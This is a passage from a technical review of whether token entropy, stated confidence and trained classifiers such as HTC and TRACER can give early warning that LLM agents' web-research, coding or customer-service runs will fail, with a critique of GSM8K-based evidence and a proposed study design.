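Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to "path switching", in which an agent drops one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then tried the Nobel Prize clue, then combined the two. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four steps. At the fifth step it found the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%, so an alarm at the fourth step would have stopped the run just before it succeeded.

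The researchers counted such switches by searching the runs for 24 patterns of wording, such as "let me try a different approach". When checked against human labels, this method almost never reported a false switch but missed about a quarter of the real ones. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37% of HLE runs, with an average of 1.3.

The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and was 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. Hard questions could cause both more switching and poor early predictions, so the researchers divided GLM's BrowseComp questions into three levels of difficulty. AUROC rose at every level, from 0.49–0.57 just before the last switch to 0.74–0.82 five steps after it.

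Switching could be the cause, but this result doesn't separate its effect from that of time. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has gathered more evidence. Li and colleagues didn't make the fairer comparison, with steps equally far from the end in runs that had not recently changed direction. They also didn't run the more direct experiment of copying a half-finished run many times and letting each copy continue. If half the copies succeeded and half failed, no signal measured before the copying could predict the outcome of any one copy.

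Another of their experiments suggests that the outcome was partly predictable. A second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its warnings had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence was better, at 0.933 against 0.806. So the unfinished runs contained some information about failure that the agent's stated confidence didn't reflect. However, the monitor isn't a single-model measurement, and repeated failed searches may partly indicate a hard question.

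### Early warnings on command-line tasks

Coding agents may be different because their actions have lasting effects. An agent that abandons a web search loses only time, but one that has rewritten a configuration file must undo the change or work with it. Li and colleagues therefore expected early confidence to be more informative in coding, and tested three of their models on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

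| Model | AUROC at 20% of the run | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.789 |

These early scores are clearly better than those for web research. The agents also changed direction less often than on BrowseComp. They did so in 50% of runs, and an average of 2.1 times per run.

But the frequency of switching can't easily explain the whole difference, because HLE runs had even fewer switches, and GLM's halfway AUROC averaged about 0.61 on HLE and BrowseComp-zh together, well below its 0.717 on Terminal-Bench. (The halfway analysis leaves out short runs, so the HLE runs in it may have had more switches than average.) Another explanation is that an agent can recognise early whether a command-line task is easy or hard. This would fit Qwen3.5-122B's AUROC of 0.760 after only a fifth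 of the run. A score that mostly tracks difficulty is useful for deciding which tasks to supervise, but less useful for detecting that a particular run is going wrong.

The Terminal-Bench comparison covers only stated confidence, so it provides no evidence that token entropy gives early warning in coding. Its result also differs from Kaddour and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Pro, where estimates made during the run became better at ranking for only one of three models. The tasks, models and prompts all differed, and Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent to make the estimates.

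### Replanning or starting again

Li and colleagues compared two existing methods for acting on an agent's stated confidence. AUQ checks confidence at every step, and if it falls below 80%, the agent pauses to reflect and make a new plan. BrowseConf-Neg checks confidence only after the agent finishes. If it is below 90%, the agent restarts the whole task with a note that its earlier answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total.

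Starting again gave higher accuracy than the other method for about the same total number of steps in all six comparisons, which covered two models on each of the three web-research benchmarks. Each extra attempt increased accuracy further.

The result supports waiting until the end in this kind of work, but the two methods differ in more than timing. A restart gives the agent a fresh context, while a new plan leaves the earlier dead ends in the context. Extra attempts might help even if runs were restarted at random, so a comparison with random restarts would show how much of the gain came from the confidence score. Restarting is also safe here because the agents only read web pages.

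### Entropy after a tool replies

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues studied how entropy changes just after an agent receives a tool's output. They recorded token probabilities from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and HLE. They ran each model alone and in the OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode harnesses. They calculated entropy from only the most likely tokens, rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, so the values aren't directly comparable with entropies over the whole vocabulary.

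Entropy often fell after tool feedback, whether the run ended with a right or a wrong answer, so a drop in entropy doesn't show that the tool has moved the agent toward a right answer. The size of the drop could still be a useful signal if it is smaller in wrong runs. Some long, wrong runs also had low mean entropy, both in OpenCode and when the model worked alone.

The harness can affect these readings because it determines what the model sees. On one HLE question, Qwen took a different route to the same answer in each of the three harnesses. In OpenClaw it recovered from a computation error, in ZeroClaw it carried on after the harness refused a command, and in OpenCode it used the results of its commands. The harness also changes which runs fail. On 198 science questions, each harness let Qwen solve 8 to 13 questions that it had missed alone, but made it fail on 18 to 36 that it had solved.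 A team that validates an entropy threshold in one harness would therefore need to retest it in another.

Run length may be a simpler warning of failure than entropy. For Gemma in OpenClaw on HLE, the 10% of attempts with the most output produced 62% of all output tokens and no correct answers. A length limit might have saved many of those tokens. However, Zhou and colleagues note that these totals don't show when failure became predictable.

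### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Token probabilities are more useful when a classifier can learn which patterns accompany failure. In January 2026, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which condenses the log-probabilities of a whole run into 48 numbers. These fall into four groups:

- how confidence changes from step to step
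- how much it varies within a step
- its values at the first and last steps
- the overall shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length

A logistic model trained on labelled runs turns these numbers into a probability of success. One version keeps all 48 numbers, while a reduced version drops those that contribute little. The small model suits the small datasets that agent runs usually provide. With 100 to 400 training runs on SimpleQA, it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks and other flexible classifiers.

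The table compares AUROCs on three sets of questions. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| Token probability, whole run | 0.692 | 0.649 | 0.551 |
| HTC, all features | 0.727 | 0.704 | 0.617 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

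The reduced version gains about 0.05 over the best simple signal on SimpleQA and GPQA, and less on HLE. That is a real improvement for a method that needs no repeated runs, but the method would still misrank about a quarter of the pairs on SimpleQA and over a third on HLE.

Most of HTC's calibration improvement on HLE probably came from learning that the agent usually fails. HTC cut the calibration error from 0.686 for last-step token probability to 0.031, and the Brier score from 0.561 to 0.090. If the original probabilities were nearly all too high, the square of the 0.686 gap accounts for 0.47 of the original Brier score. The remaining 0.09 is about what a 10% success rate would produce. At that rate, always predicting 10% would also give a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as HTC's.

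Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a trained classifier works on other tasks. A reduced version trained on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.732 on HotpotQA, about the same as the 0.729 from training on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, its AUROC was 0.629, compared with 0.706 from training on GPQA. A version trained on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE (0.645 against 0.644), but its probabilities were much less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.504 instead of 0.031.

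The hardest transfer test applied a general classifier, trained on seven datasets, to GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that need planning and tools. The classifier had a lower calibration error than one trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but it was worse at ranking (0.647 against 0.686). Last-step token probability scored 0.607. The labels came from a language-model judge that agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so some of the remaining errors may be in the labels.

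The eight datasets were mostly questions with a single answer, and none was a software-engineering benchmark. Mammen and colleagues' later comparison on Bash, SQL and Python tasks is better evidence for coding. HTC averaged about 0.70 in that comparison.

### TRACER

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, published in February, took a different approach. They chose four kinds of trouble to look for in customer-service conversations and scored each step by the worst one:

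rₜ = max(Uₜ, αRₜ, βTₜ, γCₜ).

U is the average surprise of the agent's or user's words, leaving out common words, numbers and highly predictable tokens. R measures how closely the agent repeats one of its recent messages. T is the difference in meaning between a tool call and the tool's reply, and C is the difference between the agent's message and the user's response. The weights α, β and γ control how much R, T and C count.

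The score for the whole run combines the average of its riskiest steps with its single riskiest step:

score = (1 − w) × average of the top k share of steps + w × maximum.

Suppose an agent keeps asking a customer for the same account number. Its words are easy to predict, so U is low. But if R is 0.9 and α is 1, the step's risk is at least 0.9, which reveals the loop despite the low U.

The researchers tested TRACER on the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. SAUP, an earlier method, weights each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation.

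| Signal | Range of AUROC over nine combinations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized entropy | 0.468–0.649 | 0.567 |
| Stated confidence | 0.290–0.683 | 0.508 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.533–0.686 | 0.609 |
| SAUP | 0.428–0.673 | 0.564 |
| TRACER | 0.673–0.809 | 0.726 |

The entropy scores closely match those in Oh and colleagues' pilot, although the models were different. That makes it less likely that the pilot's weak results were due to its particular two models. The semantic-entropy scores are harder to trust. In eight of the nine combinations, they are exactly 0.002 or 0.003 above the better of normalized entropy and stated confidence. Separately calculated signals would be unlikely to differ by such a consistent amount.

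TRACER beat every baseline in all nine combinations, but Tayebati and colleagues used labelled runs to choose the weights, k and w. They also used signals from the simulated user, including its token probabilities, which a human customer doesn't have. With only the agent's signals, the average AUROC fell to about 0.65. The tuned settings often gave most weight to mismatches between tool calls and replies, which don't measure the model's uncertainty.

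The evidence that TRACER gives early warning is also incomplete. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER raised an alarm within the first 20% of the run in 68% of failed airline tasks and 97% of failed retail and telecom tasks. But these figures count only failed runs, so an alarm that went off at the first step of every run would score 100%. On retail, TRACER's AUROC for finished runs was 0.673, so an alarm that catches 97% of failures probably interrupts many successful runs too.

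### Patterns of failure and high entropy are different claims

HTC and TRACER show that records of an agent's run contain information about whether it failed. Like probes trained on outcomes, they don't show that failure is more likely when entropy is higher. HTC's weights can be positive or negative, so it could treat a sudden rise in confidence, or a long run, as a sign of failure. TRACER can flag a run in which every token was nearly certain.

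An agent's actions and their results can also help detect failed runs, without token probabilities. In a pilot study by Mao on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a model of the sequence of actions and results detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.879 in the best of several settings. Simply counting how often each kind of action and result occurred gave 0.860.

This distinction helps explain why results on the same benchmark differ. On τ²-bench, average entropy scored between 0.47 and 0.66 in two studies, while TRACER scored between 0.67 and 0.81. TRACER added loops and tool replies, and used labelled runs to weight each signal. But labels don't always help. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on five signals from unfinished web searches and found no improvement. HTC uses many more features, but its main results come from finished runs, so they don't show whether those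 features would help before a run ends.

The meaning of failure also differs between tasks. In web research, a run fails if its final answer is wrong. The agent can often check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, so its final confidence has some basis. In customer service, a run fails if the automatic checks on the task fail, and an agent can issue the wrong refund and end the conversation with no sign of trouble. Coding is closer to customer service, because a faulty patch can look finished while breaking a test that the agent never ran.

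## What arithmetic benchmarks can show about agentic coding

Few studies of coding agents measure entropy, so claims that it tracks the quality of a model's reasoning are often based on school math problems. A common choice is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. A typical problem might list a baker's prices and sales and ask for the day's revenue. Each problem takes two to eight arithmetic steps and has a single number as its answer.

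Entropy over answers is easy to measure on arithmetic benchmarks because each answer is a single number. Software can extract the number from each sampled solution, and two answers are equivalent exactly when their numbers match, so comparing them requires no entailment model or test inputs. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) uses GSM8K and three similar datasets for this reason. Solutions are also short, so repeated sampling takes little compute.

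### Saturation, faulty questions and leaked answers

GSM8K is now too easy for the best models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) puts frontier accuracy at about 95% in early 2025 and notes that some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K scores. Even small open models now reach that level. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5% for Qwen3-4B.

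*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. It found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. The more direct problem for predicting failures is that there are few of them. A model with 95% accuracy gets only about 66 of the 1,319 test questions wrong.

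Many of those 66 errors may come from faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues checked 300 GSM8K questions and found 26 that were badly written and one with a wrong reference answer, a total of 9%, although their introduction gives 5%. In one question, the number of cow stalls changes from ten to twenty halfway through. If 5% to 9% of the full test set is faulty, that is 66 to 119 questions, at least as many as a strong model's total errors.

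Faulty questions can make entropy look better or worse at predicting failures than it is. A model's answers may be split between two readings of the cow problem and get marked wrong, so the high entropy appears to signal a reasoning error when it comes from an ambiguous question. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct, low-entropy answer counts as a failure that entropy didn't predict.

Models may also have seen the questions during training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested this with GSM1k, a new set of problems matched to GSM8K in difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, but frontier models showed little sign of overfitting. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that this comparison can't rule out every explanation other than leaked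 questions.

Later estimates of contamination in small models are higher. *DCR* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-7B a contamination score of 36.1% on GSM8K and adjusts its accuracy down to 38.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the modest drops on GSM1k. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also argues that GSM8K leaked into the training data of four small models. The paper's contamination signal disappeared when the researchers kept the wording of the problems but redefined the arithmetic operators.

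If a model has memorised an answer, its samples will agree from the first step and be correct. Some of the link between low entropy and correctness on GSM8K may therefore come from memorisation, which would be little help on a company's private code.

### An entropy reading after every step

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) is a good test case because its method is simple and its main result is large. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems. Zhao split each solution into steps and had the model finish the problem five times from the end of each step. The entropy of the five final numbers measured how much the answer still varied at that point.

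Suppose three of the five completions after the first step give 76 and the other two give 70 and 82. The entropy is 0.95 nats. After the next step, the split is three against two, or 0.67 nats, and after the last step all five agree, so entropy is zero. Zhao calls this solution monotone because entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats between steps. The paper often describes monotone solutions as those where entropy falls at every step, but the rule also accepts entropy that stays flat, so a solution passes even if all five completions give the same wrong number after every step.

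Of the 300 solutions, 221 were monotone, and 68.8% of those were correct. Among the other 79, 46.8% were correct. The gap is 21.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.5 to 34.3. (The paper's discussion of errors says 42 of the 79 were correct, but 46.8% means 37.)

The total fall in entropy from the first reading to the last did not predict correctness (correlation −0.06, p = 0.31). Wrong solutions had a slightly larger average fall, 0.68 nats against 0.59 for correct ones. Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy curve matters but the size of the fall does not. A simpler explanation for the null result may be that entropy starts low on easy problems and so has little room to fall.

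Zhao reports that the gap stays at exactly 21.9 points for any tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats, and treats this as a sign of robustness. But the result could hardly have changed over that range. Five answers can split in only seven ways, and the two closest entropies are 0.105 nats apart, so any rise in entropy must be at least that large as long as all five completions yield a number.

Other checks are more informative. The gap was similar with three, five or ten completions per step. After controlling for the length of the question and solution and for agreement among three separate solutions, the odds of a correct answer were still 2.4 times as high for monotone solutions as for others (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0). Zhao also tried using only the first two changes in entropy, which gave a gap of 16.7 points on 290 problems and took 60% of the computation needed to measure every step. The solutions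 averaged about five steps, though, so the first two changes cover much of a typical solution.

Signals that take less compute did about as well as Zhao's entropy rule on some measures. One measure ranks solutions from most to least trusted and averages the error rate as more are accepted, so lower is better. The entropy rule scored 0.311, trusting shorter solutions scored 0.310, and random order scored about 0.40. The entropy rule did better than solution length when Zhao accepted exactly 221 solutions (68.8% correct against 65.6%). But choosing 221 answers by agreement among three full solutions got 70.6% correct and used about 830 tokens per problem, compared with 1,500 for the entropy rule.

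### The missing 26 points

Zhao then ran the same model on all 1,319 test problems. Monotone solutions were correct 93.2% of the time and the rest 81.7%, which implies an overall accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 63.0% in the pilot. Zhao describes the pilot problems as a random sample from the same test set. Accuracy on such a sample should be within about four points of the full figure, so chance cannot explain a difference of more than 26 points.

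The paper doesn't explain it, but small changes in set-up can have effects this large. Zhao mentions that leaving out the model's chat formatting cut accuracy from about 63% to 38%. In *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 61% and 84% on GSM8K depending only on how the researchers generated its answers. A fault in extracting the final number could also be the cause.

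The pilot had 111 failures, but at the full run's error rate it would have had about 32, so roughly 80 of the failures behind the headline gap may be due to a fault in the set-up. If that fault also disturbed the five completions, it could have produced some of the apparent link between rising entropy and wrong answers.

Zhao repeated the 300-problem experiment with three other random seeds and got gaps of 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points, all well below the original 21.9. Accuracy was also higher in these runs, and percentage-point gaps have less room to be large when nearly every answer is right, so the smaller gaps may not mean a weaker effect. The table therefore adds two measures that depend less on overall accuracy, the odds ratio and the AUROC. The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer when entropy never rose divided by the odds when it did. The AUROCs are calculated from Zhao's counts.

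| Run | Overall accuracy | Entropy never rose | Entropy rose | Gap (points) | Odds ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K pilot | 63.0% | 68.8% | 46.8% | 21.9 | 2.5 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, full GSM8K | 89.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% | 11.5 | 3.1 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, 300 problems | 51.3% | 72.3% | 37.6% | 34.7 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 39.4% | 63.7% | 30.4% | 33.3 | 4.0 | 0.64 |

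By these measures, the full run supports the effect at least as well as the pilot did. Counting the rises in entropy, instead of only noting whether there were any, gives an AUROC of about 0.65 on full GSM8K and 0.72 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Some of that will be due to length, since longer solutions have more chances for entropy to rise.

The link is probably real in these two models but moderate, and the 21.9-point figure is a poor estimate of its size. On the full test set, a rule that flags every rise in entropy would catch 56% of the wrong answers and also flag 29% of the right ones.

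### Competition mathematics: two findings that seem to conflict

Two other 2026 papers tracked entropy through solutions to the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems and reached different conclusions. Both measured token entropy, whereas Zhao measured entropy over final answers.

Jiang and colleagues compared smoothed averages of entropy across many correct and incorrect solutions by reasoning models, and found that entropy fell more often and more sharply in the correct ones. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that entropy declined similarly in correct and incorrect solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base. They concluded that token entropy alone may not be enough to signal that a solution needs correcting.

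Problem difficulty could explain the difference that Jiang and colleagues saw between correct and wrong solutions. In a pooled sample, most correct solutions come from easy problems and most wrong ones from hard problems. The two curves may therefore show how models behave on easy and hard problems, rather than how correct and wrong solutions to the same problem differ. The researchers averaged over 16 random resamples, but resampling the same solutions doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. They also show a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, which holds difficulty fixed but is only one example.

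Jiang and colleagues then rewarded models for falls in entropy, and accuracy improved. This is weak evidence that entropy can detect failures, because they gave the reward only for correct final answers. Their measure also sums every token-to-token fall in entropy. In the solutions they checked, total falls and total rises were about equal, so a large total fall mostly means that entropy fluctuated a lot.

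Ding and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by having Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two models in Kim and colleagues' comparison, answer each MATH-500 question 20 times. On the 463 questions with both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones had higher mean token entropy 88% of the time. Over all the answers, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.746 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.760).

This can be true even if Kim and colleagues are right. Two entropy curves can decline at the same rate while one stays above the other, so the level of entropy may be informative even when its decline isn't. However, the signal was weakest on questions the model rarely got right, which is where a team would most need it. The model's wrong answers to those questions had lower entropy.

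Training and difficulty may explain more of the disagreement. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested whether the correct answer became more probable in 16 open models as entropy over the final answers fell. A correlation near 1 means that it consistently did, and a negative correlation means that the model usually became more certain as the correct answer became less probable. On GSM8K, the correlation for Gemma-2-9B was −0.30 before instruction tuning and 0.64 after it.

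The researchers also used algebra problems from MATH, a harder competition set. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B did well on both sets, with 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.73 on MATH. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 0.80 on GSM8K to −0.77 on MATH. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues suggest that the link weakens when problems exceed a model's ability, but that explanation is doubtful for this model because Jiang and colleagues measured what appears to be the same one at 92% on MATH-500. The method may instead have cut off the model's long reasoning before it reached an answer. A team that had checked this model only on GSM8K would have expected the opposite of what happened on MATH.

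### From a word problem to a patch

An argument from these results to coding agents needs several premises:

1. The link between entropy and errors is stable.
2. A team can measure the same quantity on a patch.
3. Coding agents make the same kinds of error as models doing arithmetic.
4. Feedback from tools doesn't break the link.
5. The models and their failure rates are comparable.
6. Passing the tests means that the patch is a success.

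Zhao's effect had the same direction in every run, which supports the finding, but its size varied. The share of solutions that the rule accepted also varied, from 74% in the pilot to 27% on MATH-500, so a team couldn't predict from one benchmark how many cases the same rule would send for review on another. Some entropy scores reversed direction between code benchmarks.

Using Zhao's method to measure the same quantity on an agent would take a great deal of compute. Finishing a 40-step run five times from the end of each step would add about 3,900 steps, nearly 100 times as many as in the original run.

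A team would then need to group the five patches by what they do. If the software treated every textual difference as a different answer, five patches would nearly always count as five answers. Entropy would then stay at its maximum of 1.61 nats, and because it never rose, Zhao's rule would accept nearly every run. Grouping by behaviour avoids this but depends on good test inputs. A team could use token entropy or stated confidence instead, but Zhao's result is not evidence for either measurement.

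A GSM8K question contains everything the model needs, so errors come from misreading the question or making a mistake in the working. A coding agent can also fail because it never opened a file it needed, or because a requirement appears only in the hidden tests. The OpenLibrary patch that Kaddour and colleagues describe failed because a second function also needed changing, and an agent that doesn't know about such a function has no reason to be uncertain about it.

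Some errors in mathematics are of this type. Kim and colleagues describe solutions that drift away from the right answer while each step still follows from the last, so nothing prompts the model to reconsider. In their intervention study, adding a doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" corrected about 15% of failed solutions. This supports the idea that some coding errors will resemble mathematical ones, but the idea remains mostly untested because no study covered here sorts errors by type in both settings and measures entropy for each.

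**Tool feedback.** In Zhao's experiment, the model wrote all the text after the question, so a rise in entropy meant that its own reasoning had made the answer less certain. For an agent, a rise can be a sign of progress. Suppose 90% of an agent's sampled continuations use one repair and 10% use another, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. A test then shows that the more common repair is wrong and leaves three equally likely alternatives. Entropy rises to 1.10 nats, and Zhao's rule would flag the run even though the agent had just discovered its mistake.

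Kim and colleagues extend their theory to agents that receive outside observations. They show that an observation can't increase uncertainty on average, though a particular one can. They also argue that tools can expose errors the model would otherwise miss, but leave how much this helps to future experiments. In the web-research runs, confidence often fell while an agent switched between lines of search, which suggests that the premise about average uncertainty is false for at least some agents.

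Zhao's full run on GSM8K had a 10.5% failure rate, while the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested failed on 65% to 78% of their tasks. If Zhao's rule flagged 56% of bad patches and 29% of good ones, matching its rates on GSM8K, and 30% of all patches were good, only 41% of the patches it accepted would be good, compared with 93% of the answers it accepted on GSM8K.

The models differ as well. Zhao used two models with 7 billion parameters, and the competition mathematics findings show that the link depends on training. The latest models would be difficult to test on the same benchmarks because they make so few mistakes. Developers have also moved on from MATH-500. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on it.

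**Tests and success.** On GSM8K, a matching number nearly always means a correct answer, apart from the faulty questions. A test suite can pass bad patches and reject good ones. If such mistakes are unrelated to entropy, they pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. With a share a of bad patches among those that pass and a share b of good patches among those that fail,

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

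If the labelling error rates a and b are 0.15 and 0.05, a true AUROC of 0.70 would be measured as 0.66. A faulty patch made of ordinary-looking code is more worrying, because it could have low entropy and also pass a weak test suite. The study would then count it as a correctly accepted success, which would make entropy look like a better predictor of failure than it is.

### What an arithmetic benchmark can settle

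GSM8K can still be used to answer narrower questions, such as whether entropy is related to errors in any setting. Zhao's results are strong evidence that entropy over a model's own answers sometimes contains information about errors.

Arithmetic benchmarks are also useful for checking an implementation. A team building an entropy monitor for agents could first run it on a few hundred word problems, where the model's accuracy and the likely AUROC are roughly known. If a model that should reach about 90% accuracy reached only 63%, the team would have reason to look for a fault before studying entropy.

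Finally, a single counterexample from an arithmetic benchmark can refute a universal claim about entropy. In Zhao's full run, entropy never rose for about 61 wrong answers, so flat or steadily falling entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer even in easy arithmetic. But a poor result on GSM8K would not show that entropy fails on code, because the premises above are just as uncertain for negative results as for positive ones.

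### A study that would support the stronger claim

The stronger claim is that entropy from the agent's own model identifies failing coding runs early enough to act on. Testing it requires real coding tasks, preferably from private repositories or written after the model's training cutoff. Before seeing any outcomes, the researchers should choose the entropy measure, how to combine its values across steps, and when to take the reading. They should take it after a fixed number of steps, such as ten, rather than halfway through, because the halfway point isn't known during a live run.

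Each task should have several runs, so that the researchers can compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem, as Ding and colleagues did for mathematics. Otherwise a score that only tracks task difficulty could be mistaken for one that detects failing runs. The score should also predict failure better than measures that are easy to obtain at the same moment, such as the number of tokens so far, an estimate of difficulty from the task description, and the results of any tests the agent has already run.

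Hidden tests can supply most of the labels, but people should also review a random sample of the patches that pass, including some with low entropy. If reviewers found faults in 15 of 100 passing patches, the true rate would probably be between 8% and 22%, which is precise enough to show whether the tests are a serious source of error.

A standard approximation gives a rough idea of how many runs the study needs. For an AUROC of A, measured on f failures and s successes, the squared standard error is

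SE² ≈ [ A(1 − A) + (f − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (s − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²) ] / (f × s).

As a check, this gives a margin of about ±0.12 for the AUROC of 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured on 100 tasks, and that matches their interval. If 30% of runs succeed and the true AUROC is 0.70, narrowing the margin to ±0.05 requires about 440 independent runs.

Showing that entropy adds predictive value to a signal that takes less compute requires more runs. Suppose entropy has an AUROC of 0.70, the best such signal has 0.65, and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would then take about 960 independent runs. Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, because they share its difficulty. With four runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the total grows by a factor of about 2.5, to 2,400 runs on 600 tasks. The confidence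 intervals should come from resampling whole tasks, as Ding and colleagues did with questions.

Those 600 tasks should come from dozens of repositories, since 600 tasks from three repositories would be weak evidence about a fourth. The researchers should use some of the repositories to set any threshold and the others to test it, then repeat the test with a second model and a second harness. They should also report how many successful runs the alarm would have interrupted. A team that only wants to know whether entropy predicts its own agent's failures on its own code would need only a smaller study.

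## Acting on an uncertainty score in deployment

To act on an uncertainty score, a team must obtain it while the agent is working and decide what to do when it is high. Obtaining the score is difficult with many commercial models. Intervening can go wrong even when the score is fairly accurate, because stopping or redirecting an agent also disrupts runs that would have succeeded.

### Which models return token probabilities

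OpenAI's API reference lists log-probabilities for assistant messages as an option, but developers report that it works only with some models and settings. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when also requesting structured output (a fixed format such as JSON). In March, a developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that the request worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models have not offered log-probabilities since o1-preview.

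These gaps matter most for agents, which usually reason before acting and write tool calls in a structured format. Support has also changed between model versions, so a team has to test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reports an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through a similar interface. A reply confirmed that the interface didn't support them. Google's native interface may behave differently.

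Teams that run an open-weight model themselves can read all of its probabilities if their software exposes them. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) ran its agents on a laptop with llama.cpp because Ollama, another program for running models locally, did not return log-probabilities.

### What repeated sampling costs on a long run

Measuring disagreement between samples doesn't require token probabilities, but it takes a lot of computation when runs are long. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) uses recorded coding runs that averaged about 65 turns and 54,000 tokens of context. If the context grows steadily and the model reprocesses it at every turn, one run requires processing about 1.8 million input tokens, and ten runs require about 18 million. Caching reduces this computation but doesn't eliminate it.

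Sampling only the next action ten times at each turn avoids running ten copies of the environment, but a 65-turn run still requires 650 generations. This method also measures disagreement about the next step rather than the run's result. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's guide, each request is limited to one sample, so every extra sample needs a separate call.

### A small model that reads a closed agent's text

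Grotov and Malykh avoid both problems by having a small open model, Qwen3-4B, calculate the probability it assigns to each token of text that a closed agent has already written. This reverses the roles in speculative decoding, where a small model proposes tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them to save time.

For each token in the agent's last three steps, the method records the token's surprisal under the small model, the gap in log-probability between the model's most probable token and the actual one, and the entropy of the model's distribution. It then calculates eight statistics for each measure, such as the mean and maximum, separately for the agent's reasoning and its actions. Adding the lengths of the two parts gives 50 features. A logistic model trained on labelled steps turns these into a probability that the next action will run without an error.

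The main agent was Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model, so its own token probabilities were available for comparison. The table shows how well each method predicted failed actions on SWE-bench Verified.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence the agent stated | 0.57 |
| Agent's own token probabilities, averaged over the run | 0.65 |
| Agent's own token probabilities, averaged over the last block | 0.68 |
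| Small model, untrained | 0.61 |
| Small model, trained, with reasoning and actions pooled | 0.71 |
| Small model, trained, with reasoning and actions scored apart | 0.77 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration on the agent's own probabilities | 0.82 |

The best result came from a classifier trained to combine the agent's own probabilities. The small model's score is no longer a single-model measurement.

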